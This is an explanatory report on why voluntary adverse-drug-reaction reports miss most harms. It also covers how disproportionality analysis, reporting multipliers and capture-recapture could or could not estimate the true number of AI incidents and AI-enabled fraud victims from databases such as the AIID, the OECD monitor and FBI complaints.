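Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects since the 1960s, and researchers who check how many side effects those reports miss usually find that it's more than nine in ten. But the share missed varies so much between reactions, and can change so suddenly, that the reports can't show how often a drug harms people. Regulators use them mainly to notice previously unknown dangers. Researchers have to look for cases themselves to learn how common a reaction is.

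### What voluntary reports are for

Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every rare side effect before a drug goes on sale. This became clear around 1960, when the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Netherlands, the UK and Denmark then set up the first national reporting systems, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

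Drug safety reporting systems collect spontaneous reports, which people send in unprompted. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm can report it to the manufacturer or the regulator without having to prove the link. The regulator's staff then look for reactions that are reported unexpectedly often with one drug. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed the US database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*. After removing 4.1 million duplicates, they had 20.7 million reports from 2004 to mid-2026.

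Doctors are selective about what they report. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which doctors' reasons for not reporting included that the reaction was already well known (76%) or too trivial (71%). They were most likely to report a serious, previously unknown reaction to a new drug. This suits the system's purpose, because a regulator learns almost nothing from the thousandth report of nausea when the drug's leaflet already lists it. But anyone trying to count cases of nausea would need that report.

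### How many reactions go unreported?

To measure how many drug reactions go unreported, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same reactions. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported.

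In the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions missing from reports ranged from 82% to 98%. That difference matters a lot when scaling up the reports. If 82% of reactions are missing, the true number is about 5.6 times the reported one, and if 98% are missing, it is 50 times. A quarter of the studies fell below this range and a quarter above it.

Doctors did not reliably report severe reactions either. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Across nineteen studies that each followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

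A Canadian study suggests that most cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis went unreported. This life-threatening condition, usually a reaction to a drug, makes the skin blister and peel off. In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues found that Canada's monitoring programme had received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000, including six deaths. Hospitals had recorded 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers other skin conditions, and the researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis. On that basis, doctors had reported about 4% of cases.

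The estimate of 674 depends heavily on the 15.5% figure. The researchers also asked 22 burn centres directly, and 14 of them had admitted a total of 250 cases, which would put the reported share at 10%. That share is probably too high, since the count leaves out patients treated elsewhere. Either way, at least nine in ten cases of a disease that sends people to burn units never reached the programme.

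Some hospitals have much higher reporting rates. Aung and colleagues describe a study at one Australian centre in which staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In another study, covering several Australian hospitals, 43.7% of 222 episodes of anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) to antimicrobial drugs were reported. However, the anaphylaxis reports went to each hospital's own system, and such reports may never reach a national regulator.

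*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,200 suspected reactions that health workers recorded in Ho, a municipality in Ghana, from 2015 to 2019. Only 36 of these reports reached the national centre. Another 1,188, from programmes such as school deworming, reached the municipal health directorate, which never forwarded them. Teaching nurses to recognise reactions would not have got those 1,188 reports to the national centre, because someone had already recognised the reactions. The study could not count reactions that nobody wrote down.

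Patients often don't report an adverse drug reaction because they don't recognise it or don't know that they can report it. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies, and patients gave reasons like these in 10 of them. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report.

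### Why the reported share changes

If the same share of harms always went unreported, a rising number of reports would still mean rising harm, after allowing for changes in use. Drug-safety researchers have examined several factors that might change that share and found that some matter much more than others.

A drug's age may also affect how often people report reactions to it. In 1984 a researcher named Weber noticed that UK reports on seven anti-inflammatory painkillers peaked in the second year after approval and then declined, perhaps because doctors stopped reporting mild reactions. If this "Weber effect" held generally, analysts could correct for it. A 2004 study found it for the same class of drugs in the US. But Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, followed 15 newer drugs, nearly all for cancer,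 for five years and found that none fitted the pattern. Reports on four drugs rose every year, and reports on two were lowest in the second year, when the Weber effect would produce a peak. Dividing reports by estimated sales, which the team could do for seven drugs, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Other results are mixed. Fierce Pharma's *Adverseevents Debunks Previously Accepted Limitation in the Use of Faers Data*, a company announcement, describes a study of 62 drugs in which reports mostly rose for three quarters, as sales would, and then levelled off. In *Diverging Safety Signals*, only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy shows Weber's peak. So drug safety has no standard correction for a product's age that could be applied to AI products. If a chatbot's incident count falls in its third year, the chatbot may have become safer, or journalists may have lost interest.

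The effect of publicity on reporting is harder to judge. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) list earlier studies that found an effect, including a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown with statins after the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued an alert about one of them. They then tested whether alerts generally increase reports. For 43 drugs, they compared the half-year after a real FDA alert with the half-year after a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones.

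This is decent evidence that a routine alert doesn't usually cause a surge in reports, though publicity still might. The FDA often issues an alert because reports are already rising, so the sham dates may fall during that rise. The team's data suggest this, since over a full year, reports of the specific reaction named in the alert rose by a median of 59% after the sham dates and fell by 5% after the real ones. Most of the researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company that mines FAERS data and so had an interest in the data being sound.

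Lawsuits have a much clearer effect. Qi and colleagues found that lawyers had filed 84.5% of the reports of bone death outside the jaw in people taking tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug that is the subject of mass litigation in the US. By comparison, lawyers filed 3.1% of the 3.7 million FAERS reports sampled in *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events before and during a pandemic*. The share of tenofovir reports linked to lawsuits may be even higher than 84.5%, because a law firm's client can also file as an ordinary consumer. Lawsuits could inflate AI incident counts in the same way, since the AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts allegations from court filings.

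Rule changes can cause the most abrupt shifts in the number of reports. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) analysed 407,882 German reports from 2012 to 2021, excluding vaccines. They divided each year's reports by the number of patients who had received at least one outpatient prescription, so greater use of medicines can't explain the results.

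| Reports per 10,000 patients with a prescription | 2012 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

Reports of drug reactions in Germany roughly doubled between 2017 and 2018 because of a change in reporting rules, not because medicines became more dangerous. An EU directive required drug companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database, and its transition period ended in November 2017. Reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 patients from 2012 to 2020, while non-serious reports from consumers rose 32.5-fold.

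Dubrall and colleagues could see this only because each report recorded who had sent it and how serious the reaction was. The yearly totals alone would have shown an alarming jump. The flat line for serious reactions is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that serious harm was stable, since better reporting could have hidden a real fall. If a government ordered AI companies to pass on every user complaint, its AI incident count would probably jump for the same reason.

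### Finding a signal without knowing how many people took the drug

FAERS doesn't record how many people take each drug, so analysts compare reports with other reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. They check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. Here is an invented example.

| | Reports naming the reaction | Other reports | Total |
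|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reaction appears in 10% of the reports for this drug and 2% of the reports for the others. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(30 / 300) / (200 / 10,000) = 5

Analysts often use the reporting odds ratio instead, as *Real-World Safety Profile of Proton Pump Inhibitors in Infants* does. It divides the product of one diagonal of the table by the product of the other. Here it is (30 × 9,800) / (270 × 200), or about 5.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 8.1. If the reaction were as common in this drug's reports as in reports for other drugs, we would expect it in about six of the drug's 300 reports. It appears in 30, which is a signal that somebody should investigate.

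The ratio doesn't change when doctors underreport every kind of reaction to a drug by the same proportion. If they had reported only half as many reactions of each kind to this drug, the top row would show 15 out of 150, and the ratio would still be 5. The method therefore remains useful in a system that misses most reactions.

But the ratio doesn't measure incidence. Suppose doctors report one in ten of these reactions, so the 30 reports represent 300 people. If 3,000 people took the drug, one in ten of them had the reaction. If three million took it, one in 10,000 did. The table is the same in both cases. The ratio also depends on how many reports the drug gets for other reactions. If the drug also caused a lot of nausea and had 1,500 reports in total, the same 30 cases would be 2% of them, the ratio would be 1, and the signal would disappear even though just as many people had been hurt.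 *Fifteen-year real-world pharmacovigilance of multiple sclerosis disease-modifying therapies* warns that analysts can't convert such ratios into incidence rates or absolute risks.

Publicity distorts the ratio when it increases reporting of one reaction more than others. If a television programme about the reaction prompted 30 more people to report it, the drug would have 60 such reports out of 330, and the ratio would rise from 5 to 9.1 with no additional injuries.

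Many reports about a different drug can have the opposite effect, called masking. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 reports of the same reaction against another product. The bottom row becomes 1,200 out of 11,000, or 10.9%, and the ratio for our drug falls to 0.9, which makes a real danger look slightly less common than normal.

The analysis by Qi and colleagues shows both distortions. Tenofovir disoproxil had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9 for bone death outside the jaw. When they kept only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.3, close to the 6.2 in Canada's database and near the 10.5 in Japan's. The litigation had apparently inflated the US signal about 25-fold, although some signal remained. To check for masking, they examined 34 common drugs with no plausible link to the condition. Their ratios should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. Removing the drugs that dominated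 the reports raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold.

### Could disproportionality analysis work on AI incidents?

In principle, an analyst could put an AI system in place of the drug and a type of harm in place of the reaction. The method would then show, for example, whether self-harm made up an unusual share of the reported incidents involving one company's chatbot. The analyst wouldn't need to know how many people used the chatbot, a number outsiders rarely have.

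The public AI incident databases are too small for this kind of analysis. Qi and colleagues had 24,087 reports of a single rare condition. In mid-2026 the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents of every kind, and the AIID had about 1,460. Suppose the AIID had 60 incidents for one chatbot, three involving self-harm, and 1,400 for all other systems, 14 involving self-harm. The proportional reporting ratio would again be 5, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from 1.5 to 18.6. But if an editor removed one of the three incidents as a duplicate, the interval would run from 0.8 to 15.6, which includes 1, so there would no longer be a signal.

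Many AI incidents are recorded without the name of the system involved. In the databases that Allmendinger and colleagues merged, about 45% of deliberate misuse cases have no known supplier or deployer. In drug safety, by contrast, Qi and colleagues could match 97.7% of their report volume to a drug's active ingredient after a lot of cleaning.

Even a name may not identify a stable product. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, whereas a tablet contains the same ingredient from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT failed far less often in self-harm conversations at the end of 2025 than at the start. Pooling the year's incidents under "ChatGPT" would mix what were in effect several products.

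Drug reports also use a shared dictionary of medical terms, while AI databases define and classify incidents differently. But the medical dictionary has no separate term for avascular necrosis, which often affects the hip, so many cases are recorded under a general term that also covers bone death in the jaw, a different condition with different causes. Qi and colleagues found 47 apparent signals, but 20 disappeared after they accounted for jaw cases and reports from non-professionals.

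News coverage can raise the ratio even if the chatbot stays the same. After the first widely covered suicide linked to a chatbot, journalists are more likely to write about the next one than about the same chatbot's bad tax advice. If they wrote more about every failure of a famous company, the ratio would cancel that out, just as it cancels out doctors' general reluctance to report.

So we could learn little about particular AI systems from this method today. It would be more likely to work with an official register that required reporters to name the product and version, used fixed codes for harms and received many thousands of reports. Even then, investigators could use it to decide where to look, but not to estimate the rate of harm.

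### Looking for harm instead of waiting for reports

In active surveillance, researchers choose a group of people and check all of them for harm. Because they know how many people they checked, they can calculate the rate of harm and see what share of the cases spontaneous reports had captured.

Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, calculated spontaneous and active reporting rates for glaucoma drops and artificial tears made by their employer, a Mexican company. For the spontaneous rate, they divided the number of reactions reported to the company across Latin America by the number of daily doses it had sold. For the active rate, staff telephoned patients in Peru up to three times over 30 or 60 days to ask about reactions.

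| | Glaucoma drops | Artificial tears |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions reported spontaneously | 75 | 26 |
| Daily doses sold | 195 million | 133 million |
| Reported reactions per 10,000 doses | 0.0038 | 0.0020 |
| Patients telephoned | 246 | 212 |
| Reactions found by telephone | 94 | 35 |
| Reactions found per 10,000 doses | 63.7 | 55.0 |

By this measure, the company heard about one reaction in 16,600 for the glaucoma drops and one in 28,000 for the artificial tears. Every reaction the callers found with either product was mild, and eye irritation made up 81% of those found with the glaucoma drops. Few people would write to a manufacturer because their eye drops stung. Some of the doses sold may also never have been used, which would make the spontaneous rate look too low.

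The spontaneous reports for the glaucoma drops, however, included two serious reactions and about three times as many kinds of reaction as the telephone calls found. With only 246 patients, the callers could easily have missed a serious reaction that affected one patient in 200. Active surveillance of a small group measures common harms well but may miss rare ones.

Hospitals have the advantage of already holding a record of each patient's stay. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, reviewed the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals. Nurses and pharmacists typically read the records first, looking for "triggers" such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. Each trigger prompts a closer check of whether treatment injured the patient, and a doctor makes the final decision.

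This review found 354 injuries. An automated search of the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained four. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so neglect doesn't explain the low number of voluntary reports. At one hospital, researchers also checked every record in even more detail. Compared with that check, the trigger method had identified 94.9% of the injured patients and wrongly flagged no one else, while the voluntary reports had identified none of the injured patients.

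Reviewers still depend on what staff wrote in the record. Somebody also has to read it, which is why hospitals usually review a sample.

In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department reported, from a national review of hospital records, that staff had not filed incident reports for most injuries. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), staff had voluntarily reported none of the "never events", errors so grave that they should never happen. TechTarget says the inspector general's report found that hospitals missed 86% of harm.

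Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the inspector general asked hospitals about 266 harm events that record reviewers had found among patients discharged in October 2018. The hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had missed another 16%. They were as likely to miss severe harm as temporary harm. Staff said they hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes the problem to narrow definitions of harm.

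Hospitals had therefore gone from capturing about 14% of harm to capturing at least 35%. Over roughly the same decade, the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm barely changed, from 27% in October 2008 to about a quarter in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Someone who saw only the hospitals' own counts might think care had become two and a half times as dangerous. The two capture rates aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, but those systems partly explain the improvement. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, record reviews flagged 54% and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, so hospitals found more harm largely because they had started to look for it.

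Hospitals didn't always report the events they captured to anyone outside. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five.

### Why one multiplier can't serve for every harm

Once researchers know what share of cases people report, they can estimate the total from the number of reports. If people report one case in ten, each report stands for ten cases. Vaccine researchers have measured this share for several reactions, and it varies greatly between them.

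The US collects spontaneous reports about vaccines in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). In 1995, Rosenthal and Chen estimated that VAERS received reports of roughly 70% of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of the rashes that followed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 2020, Miller and colleagues compared VAERS with rates from studies of medical records. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, and 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

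| Harm | Source | Share reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reactions to glaucoma drops | Contreras-Salinas and colleagues | 0.006% | 16,600 |
| Rash after measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Rosenthal and Chen | Under 1% | Over 100 |
| Injury during a hospital stay | Classen and colleagues | 1% | 98 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | Mittmann and colleagues | 4–10% | 10–27 |
| Anaphylaxis after a vaccine | Miller and colleagues | 13–76% | 1.3–7.7 |
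| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | Aung and colleagues | 71.6% | 1.4 |
| Polio from the oral vaccine | Rosenthal and Chen | About 70% | 1.4 |

Applying the multiplier for rashes to polio would turn 50 reported cases into more than 5,000, when the true number was probably about 70. Even for similar harms, a multiplier from one reporting system may not apply in another. The multiplier for severe skin reactions was 1.4 at one Australian centre, while the multiplier for the most severe of these reactions was at least 10 in Canada's national programme.

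People have made this mistake with COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021, Kirsch, Rose and Crawford calculated that the rate of anaphylaxis in a study of vaccinated hospital employees was 41 times the rate in VAERS. They then applied the same factor to reports of deaths and concluded that the vaccines had killed more than 150,000 Americans. But the reporting rate for anaphylaxis can't be used to estimate the reporting rate for deaths. US rules required vaccination providers to report deaths after a COVID-19 vaccination whatever the cause, so people probably reported a much larger share of deaths than of allergic reactions. The rule also brought in reports of deaths that the vaccine didn't cause, and a multiplier inflates those too.

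The company received two reports of serious reactions to the glaucoma drops. Multiplying them by 16,600 would give an alarming total of about 33,000, but that factor comes almost entirely from people who didn't report stinging eyes. The callers found no serious reactions, so the study provides no multiplier for serious reactions. An analyst would make the same mistake by measuring how many robotaxi crashes the AIID misses, then using that factor to scale up its records of chatbot users who harmed themselves.

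## Can AI harm counts be corrected with multipliers or overlapping lists?

Neither method can yet produce a reliable total for AI harm. The multiplier method divides the number of reported cases by the share of victims who report, and for consumer fraud that share ranges from far below 1% to about 20%. Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between separate lists, but the main AI incident databases draw on much of the same news, which tends to make the estimate too low. With better data, both methods could work for some AI harms.

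### From 62,000 complaints to a million victims

AI-enabled investment fraud is a good test for multipliers because the FBI counts complaints about it and researchers have measured how often fraud victims complain. In a typical cryptocurrency scam, someone befriends the victim online, shows them fake profits on a fake trading platform, and disappears once the victim has paid in enough. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 41,557 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, with losses of $5.8 billion (*2024 IC3 Annual Report*), and 61,559 complaints in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

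In 2025, the FBI began labelling complaints that mention AI. That year, 4,356 of the 72,984 complaints about investment fraud mentioned AI, and the victims in those cases reported losing $632 million.

The best-known reporting rate comes from *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which used surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If the same percentage of cryptocurrency victims complained to the FBI, the 61,559 complaints would imply 1.28 million victims, or about 21 per complaint. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the reporting rate.

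| Share of victims who complain | Cryptocurrency investment victims, 2025 | Investment fraud victims, scaled from the 4,356 complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 million | 436,000 |
| 2% | 3.1 million | 218,000 |
| 4.8% | 1.28 million | 91,000 |
| 10% | 616,000 | 44,000 |

The 4.8% figure is too broad to apply to FBI complaints because it covers complaints to every level of government and to the Better Business Bureaus. Anderson found that under 1% of victims had complained to a state authority or a federal agency such as the FBI. That lower rate would correspond to the top row of the table or beyond.

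But the surveys covered much smaller losses. The median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, while the average cryptocurrency investment complaint to the FBI involved about $117,000. Someone who has lost their retirement savings is surely more likely to contact the FBI than someone who paid $100 for useless diet pills. If only 2% of victims complained and the others lost as much on average, cryptocurrency investment fraud alone would have cost $361 billion in 2025, but the FTC's highest estimate for all consumer fraud in 2024 is $195.9 billion. So either more than 2% of victims complained or the victims who didn't complain lost much less, and probably both are true.

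Reporting also varies by type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with under 1% of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. These figures don't indicate the reporting rate for cryptocurrency fraud.

The age of the surveys may matter less, because complaint rates hardly changed between 2005 and 2017, though they could have changed since. The FTC cites a study which found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. FBI complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose 48% between 2024 and 2025. With a fixed multiplier, the estimated number of victims would also rise 48%, but complaints would have risen just as much if the number of victims had stayed level and the share who complained had risen from 4.8% to 7.1%.

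### How many of these scams used AI?

The FBI's AI label means only that a complaint refers to AI. It would miss cases where victims never suspected that a chatbot had written a scammer's messages, and it would include a complaint about a fake "AI trading app" even if the scammers had used no AI.

Total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, but complaints mentioning AI account for only $632 million. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the gap isn't evidence of that, because it would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

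Six percent of investment fraud complaints mention AI. If scammers used AI in 6% of all cases and 10% of victims complain, there were about 44,000 victims of AI-enabled investment fraud in 2025. If scammers used AI in half of all cases and 2% of victims complain, there were 1.8 million, or 42 times as many. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, so this range would be just narrow enough to allow one.

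### The FTC's two estimates

The FTC has the same difficulty with fraud in general. Its complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, which also includes reports from other organisations, recorded about $12.8 billion in reported consumer losses for 2024. In a report on older adults, the FTC (2025) estimated that the true total was either $195.9 billion or $31.3 billion, depending on how many victims it assumed had reported.

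The reporting rates come from *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, in which Raval took nine companies that the FTC had pursued for fraud and looked for their victims among the complaints in Sentinel. This is better than asking people whether they complained, because it doesn't rely on their memory. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Investigators use Sentinel to choose their targets, so these companies may have attracted more complaints than most.

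Both FTC estimates use the 2.0% rate for losses under $1,000 and the 6.7% rate for losses from $1,000 to $10,000. For larger losses, the high estimate again uses 6.7%, while the low one assumes that every victim reported.

| Loss per victim | Reported losses | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
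| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total, after rounding | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

All of the roughly $165 billion difference comes from the victims with the largest losses, who made up 13% of people who reported a loss but 93% of the reported losses. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the FTC had no measured reporting rate for this group. The lower figure, which the FTC itself calls "very conservative", unrealistically assumes that all of these victims report. If half of their losses had been reported to Sentinel, the total would be about $43 billion.

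Even the 2.0% is an average of very different cases. Raval's earlier slides, *What Determines Consumer Complaints?* (2016), list one case with 12,311,307 victims and 4,271 complaints, or about one complaint for every 2,900 victims. A rate of 2.0% would mean one for every 50.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has applied a multiplier to AI fraud anyway. In *The Scam Economy* (2026), the group scaled up the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024 to at least $119 billion. It estimated $148.2 billion for 2025, with $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026).

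The group's AI estimate is 7.1 times the $893 million in reported losses from all FBI complaints that mention AI. The ratio is also 7.1 for cryptocurrency fraud and for the overall total, so the group apparently used one multiplier for everything. As a result, its estimate of total losses grew by 26% between 2024 and 2025 only because reported losses did. beSpacific writes that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's total already includes complaints that mention AI, so adding the AI estimate would count those losses twice.

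The FTC's assumptions show how uncertain the $6.3 billion is. If losses in the AI complaints were spread across small and large cases as they are in Sentinel, the $893 million would become $2.2 billion under the low assumption and $13.7 billion under the high one.

### Estimating the total from an overlap

Capture-recapture needs no reporting rate from another study. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a later catch have marks.

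Two incident lists can play the part of the two catches. Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 are on both. List A therefore contains 30% of the incidents on list B. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 300 incidents are 30% of the total, which must be 1,000. As a formula:

estimated total = incidents on A × incidents on B / incidents on both

The two lists together hold 440 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 560. The 95% interval for the total is about 810 to 1,190.

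Shared news sources can badly distort this result. In the invented example below, the true total is 1,000 incidents, but newspapers covered 200 of them widely and barely mentioned the other 800.

| | All incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 200 | 180 | 120 | 108 |
| Barely covered | 800 | 120 | 80 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 120 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has doubled to 120, so the formula gives 300 × 200 / 120, or 500, which misses half of the incidents. The 95% interval is also narrower, at about 460 to 540, so this wrong estimate looks more precise than the correct one did.

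The overlap in this example grew because famous incidents were more likely to appear on each list, not because anyone copied entries. Researchers who knew how much coverage each incident had received could apply the formula to each row separately and get the correct numbers, 200 and 800. They still couldn't estimate how many incidents received no coverage, because neither list would contain any of them.

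### Do AI incident databases meet the conditions?

The formula is reliable only if the lists are independent, researchers correctly match incidents across lists, the set of incidents doesn't change between lists, and every incident has a similar chance of appearing on a given list. The AIID, the OECD's AIM and AIAAIC meet none of these conditions well.

All three databases depend heavily on the news, and one sometimes submits incidents directly to another. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. In the first example, suppose that 25 of the 60 shared incidents were on list A only because the editors of list B had submitted them. Without those 25, list A would have 275 incidents and share 35 with list B, and the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,571. AIAAIC doesn't publish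 who submits its incidents, so outsiders can't fully check how much the two databases influence each other.

Two databases can also overlap too little, which makes the formula's total too high. This would happen if one covered mostly American incidents and the other mostly Asian ones. For these three databases, the shared reliance on well-publicised cases probably matters more.

Matching the incidents is difficult because the AIID and AIAAIC have only six data fields in common, according to Agarwal and Nene. One of the six is an identification number that each database assigns independently. Another is the date, which is a weak clue because Allmendinger and colleagues found that the listed date is often months after the harm began. If researchers overlooked 20 of the 60 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Allmendinger and colleagues kept records separate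 when they were unsure whether two matched, which would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

Overlaps can be hard to count even within one organisation's data. One FBI table lists 7,623 complaints from 2025 that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, and another lists 8,712.

New AI incidents keep happening, so researchers would have to compare only incidents that began in a fixed period, such as 2025, and then wait for late entries. AIM's duplicate entries would raise the estimate because they make its list longer without adding incidents.

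The databases also differ in what they include. Agarwal and Nene point out that some AIAAIC entries, such as one about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures, might not count as AI incidents elsewhere. If 100 of list A's 300 incidents fell outside list B's definition, those 100 could never appear on both lists. Leaving them out would reduce the estimate from 1,000 to 667, and the new estimate would cover only the types of harm that both lists include.

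The present databases can support only rough estimates, as their records on chatbots and self-harm show. For 2025, the AIID has six individual cases and AIM has three. If all three AIM cases are also in the AIID, the formula gives a total of six. If two are, it gives nine, and if only one is, it gives 18. If none are, the formula divides by zero, and a standard correction for small samples gives 27. Any of these totals would cover only the kinds of cases that reach the news.

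### Adding a third list

With three lists, researchers can measure some of the dependence between them instead of assuming there is none. Suppose a third list, C, comes from a source unrelated to the news and contains a random 20% of the 1,000 incidents in the table above. Every incident then falls into one of eight groups, depending on which lists include it. Researchers can count seven of these groups, but not the incidents missing from all three lists.

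| Lists that contain the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24 |
| A and B only | 96 |
| A and C only | 36 |
| B and C only | 16 |
| A only | 144 |
| B only | 64 |
| C only | 124 |
| None | Unknown |

A log-linear model describes the logarithm of the expected number in each group as a sum of terms:

log(expected number) = baseline + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC

The terms A, B and C reflect how much each list catches, and a term applies only to incidents on the lists it names. AB reflects how much more often incidents appear on both A and B than they would if the lists were independent, and AC and BC do the same for the other pairs. There are seven terms and seven known counts, so researchers can calculate all the terms and use them to predict the eighth group. The calculation reduces to:

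incidents on no list = (24 × 144 × 64 × 124) / (96 × 36 × 16) = 496

The three lists together contain 504 incidents, so the total is 1,000, which is correct. Using A and B alone gave 500.

This works only if the link between A and B is equally strong among incidents on list C and incidents missing from it. If the link were twice as strong among the missing ones, the lists would have missed 992 incidents instead of 496, but all seven known counts would be the same, so researchers can't tell from the data which total is right. A fourth list would let them test this assumption, but they would have to make a similar one about all four lists.

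Adding more lists doesn't help to estimate harms that could never appear on any of them. If banks' scoring models had also wrongly refused loans to 10,000 people who never found out, the seven counts wouldn't change, and neither would the estimate of 1,000. The method only estimates how many incidents the lists missed by chance, among those they could have caught.

### Better data for both methods

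A multiplier for AI investment fraud needs a reporting rate measured on that kind of fraud, separately for small and large losses. That rate would be hard to measure with an ordinary survey. If there were 1.28 million victims a year among about 260 million US adults, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 49 victims, and only two or three of them would have complained. False positives could easily outnumber the real victims.

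Records from scam operations would be more useful. When police raid an operation, its files may list thousands of victims, and the FBI could search its complaints for those victims, as Raval did with the FTC's cases. The scammers' messages and software might also show which victims they had approached with AI. Together, these records would show what share of victims file reports and what share were approached with AI, at least for operations that police catch.

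Capture-recapture needs lists that incidents enter by different routes. For people injured by robotaxis, researchers could compare hospital admissions, insurance claims and complaints to a transport regulator. None of these depends on a journalist reporting the incident, and they usually include names, dates and places, which make matching easier. The lists still wouldn't be fully independent, because a badly hurt person is more likely to appear on all three, so researchers should estimate minor and serious injuries separately. Researchers would also need legal permission to link medical and insurance records.

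Court records could supply another list. Agarwal and Nene describe an AI Litigation Database that follows cases from the first complaint to the verdict. But lawsuits attract reporters, so a list of court cases would not be independent of a news-based database and would be a poor match for it. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM. Researchers could treat these sources as separate lists if the OECD recorded every source through which it learned of an incident. Otherwise, AIM would cover more incidents, but researchers couldn't tell which ones appeared in more than one source.

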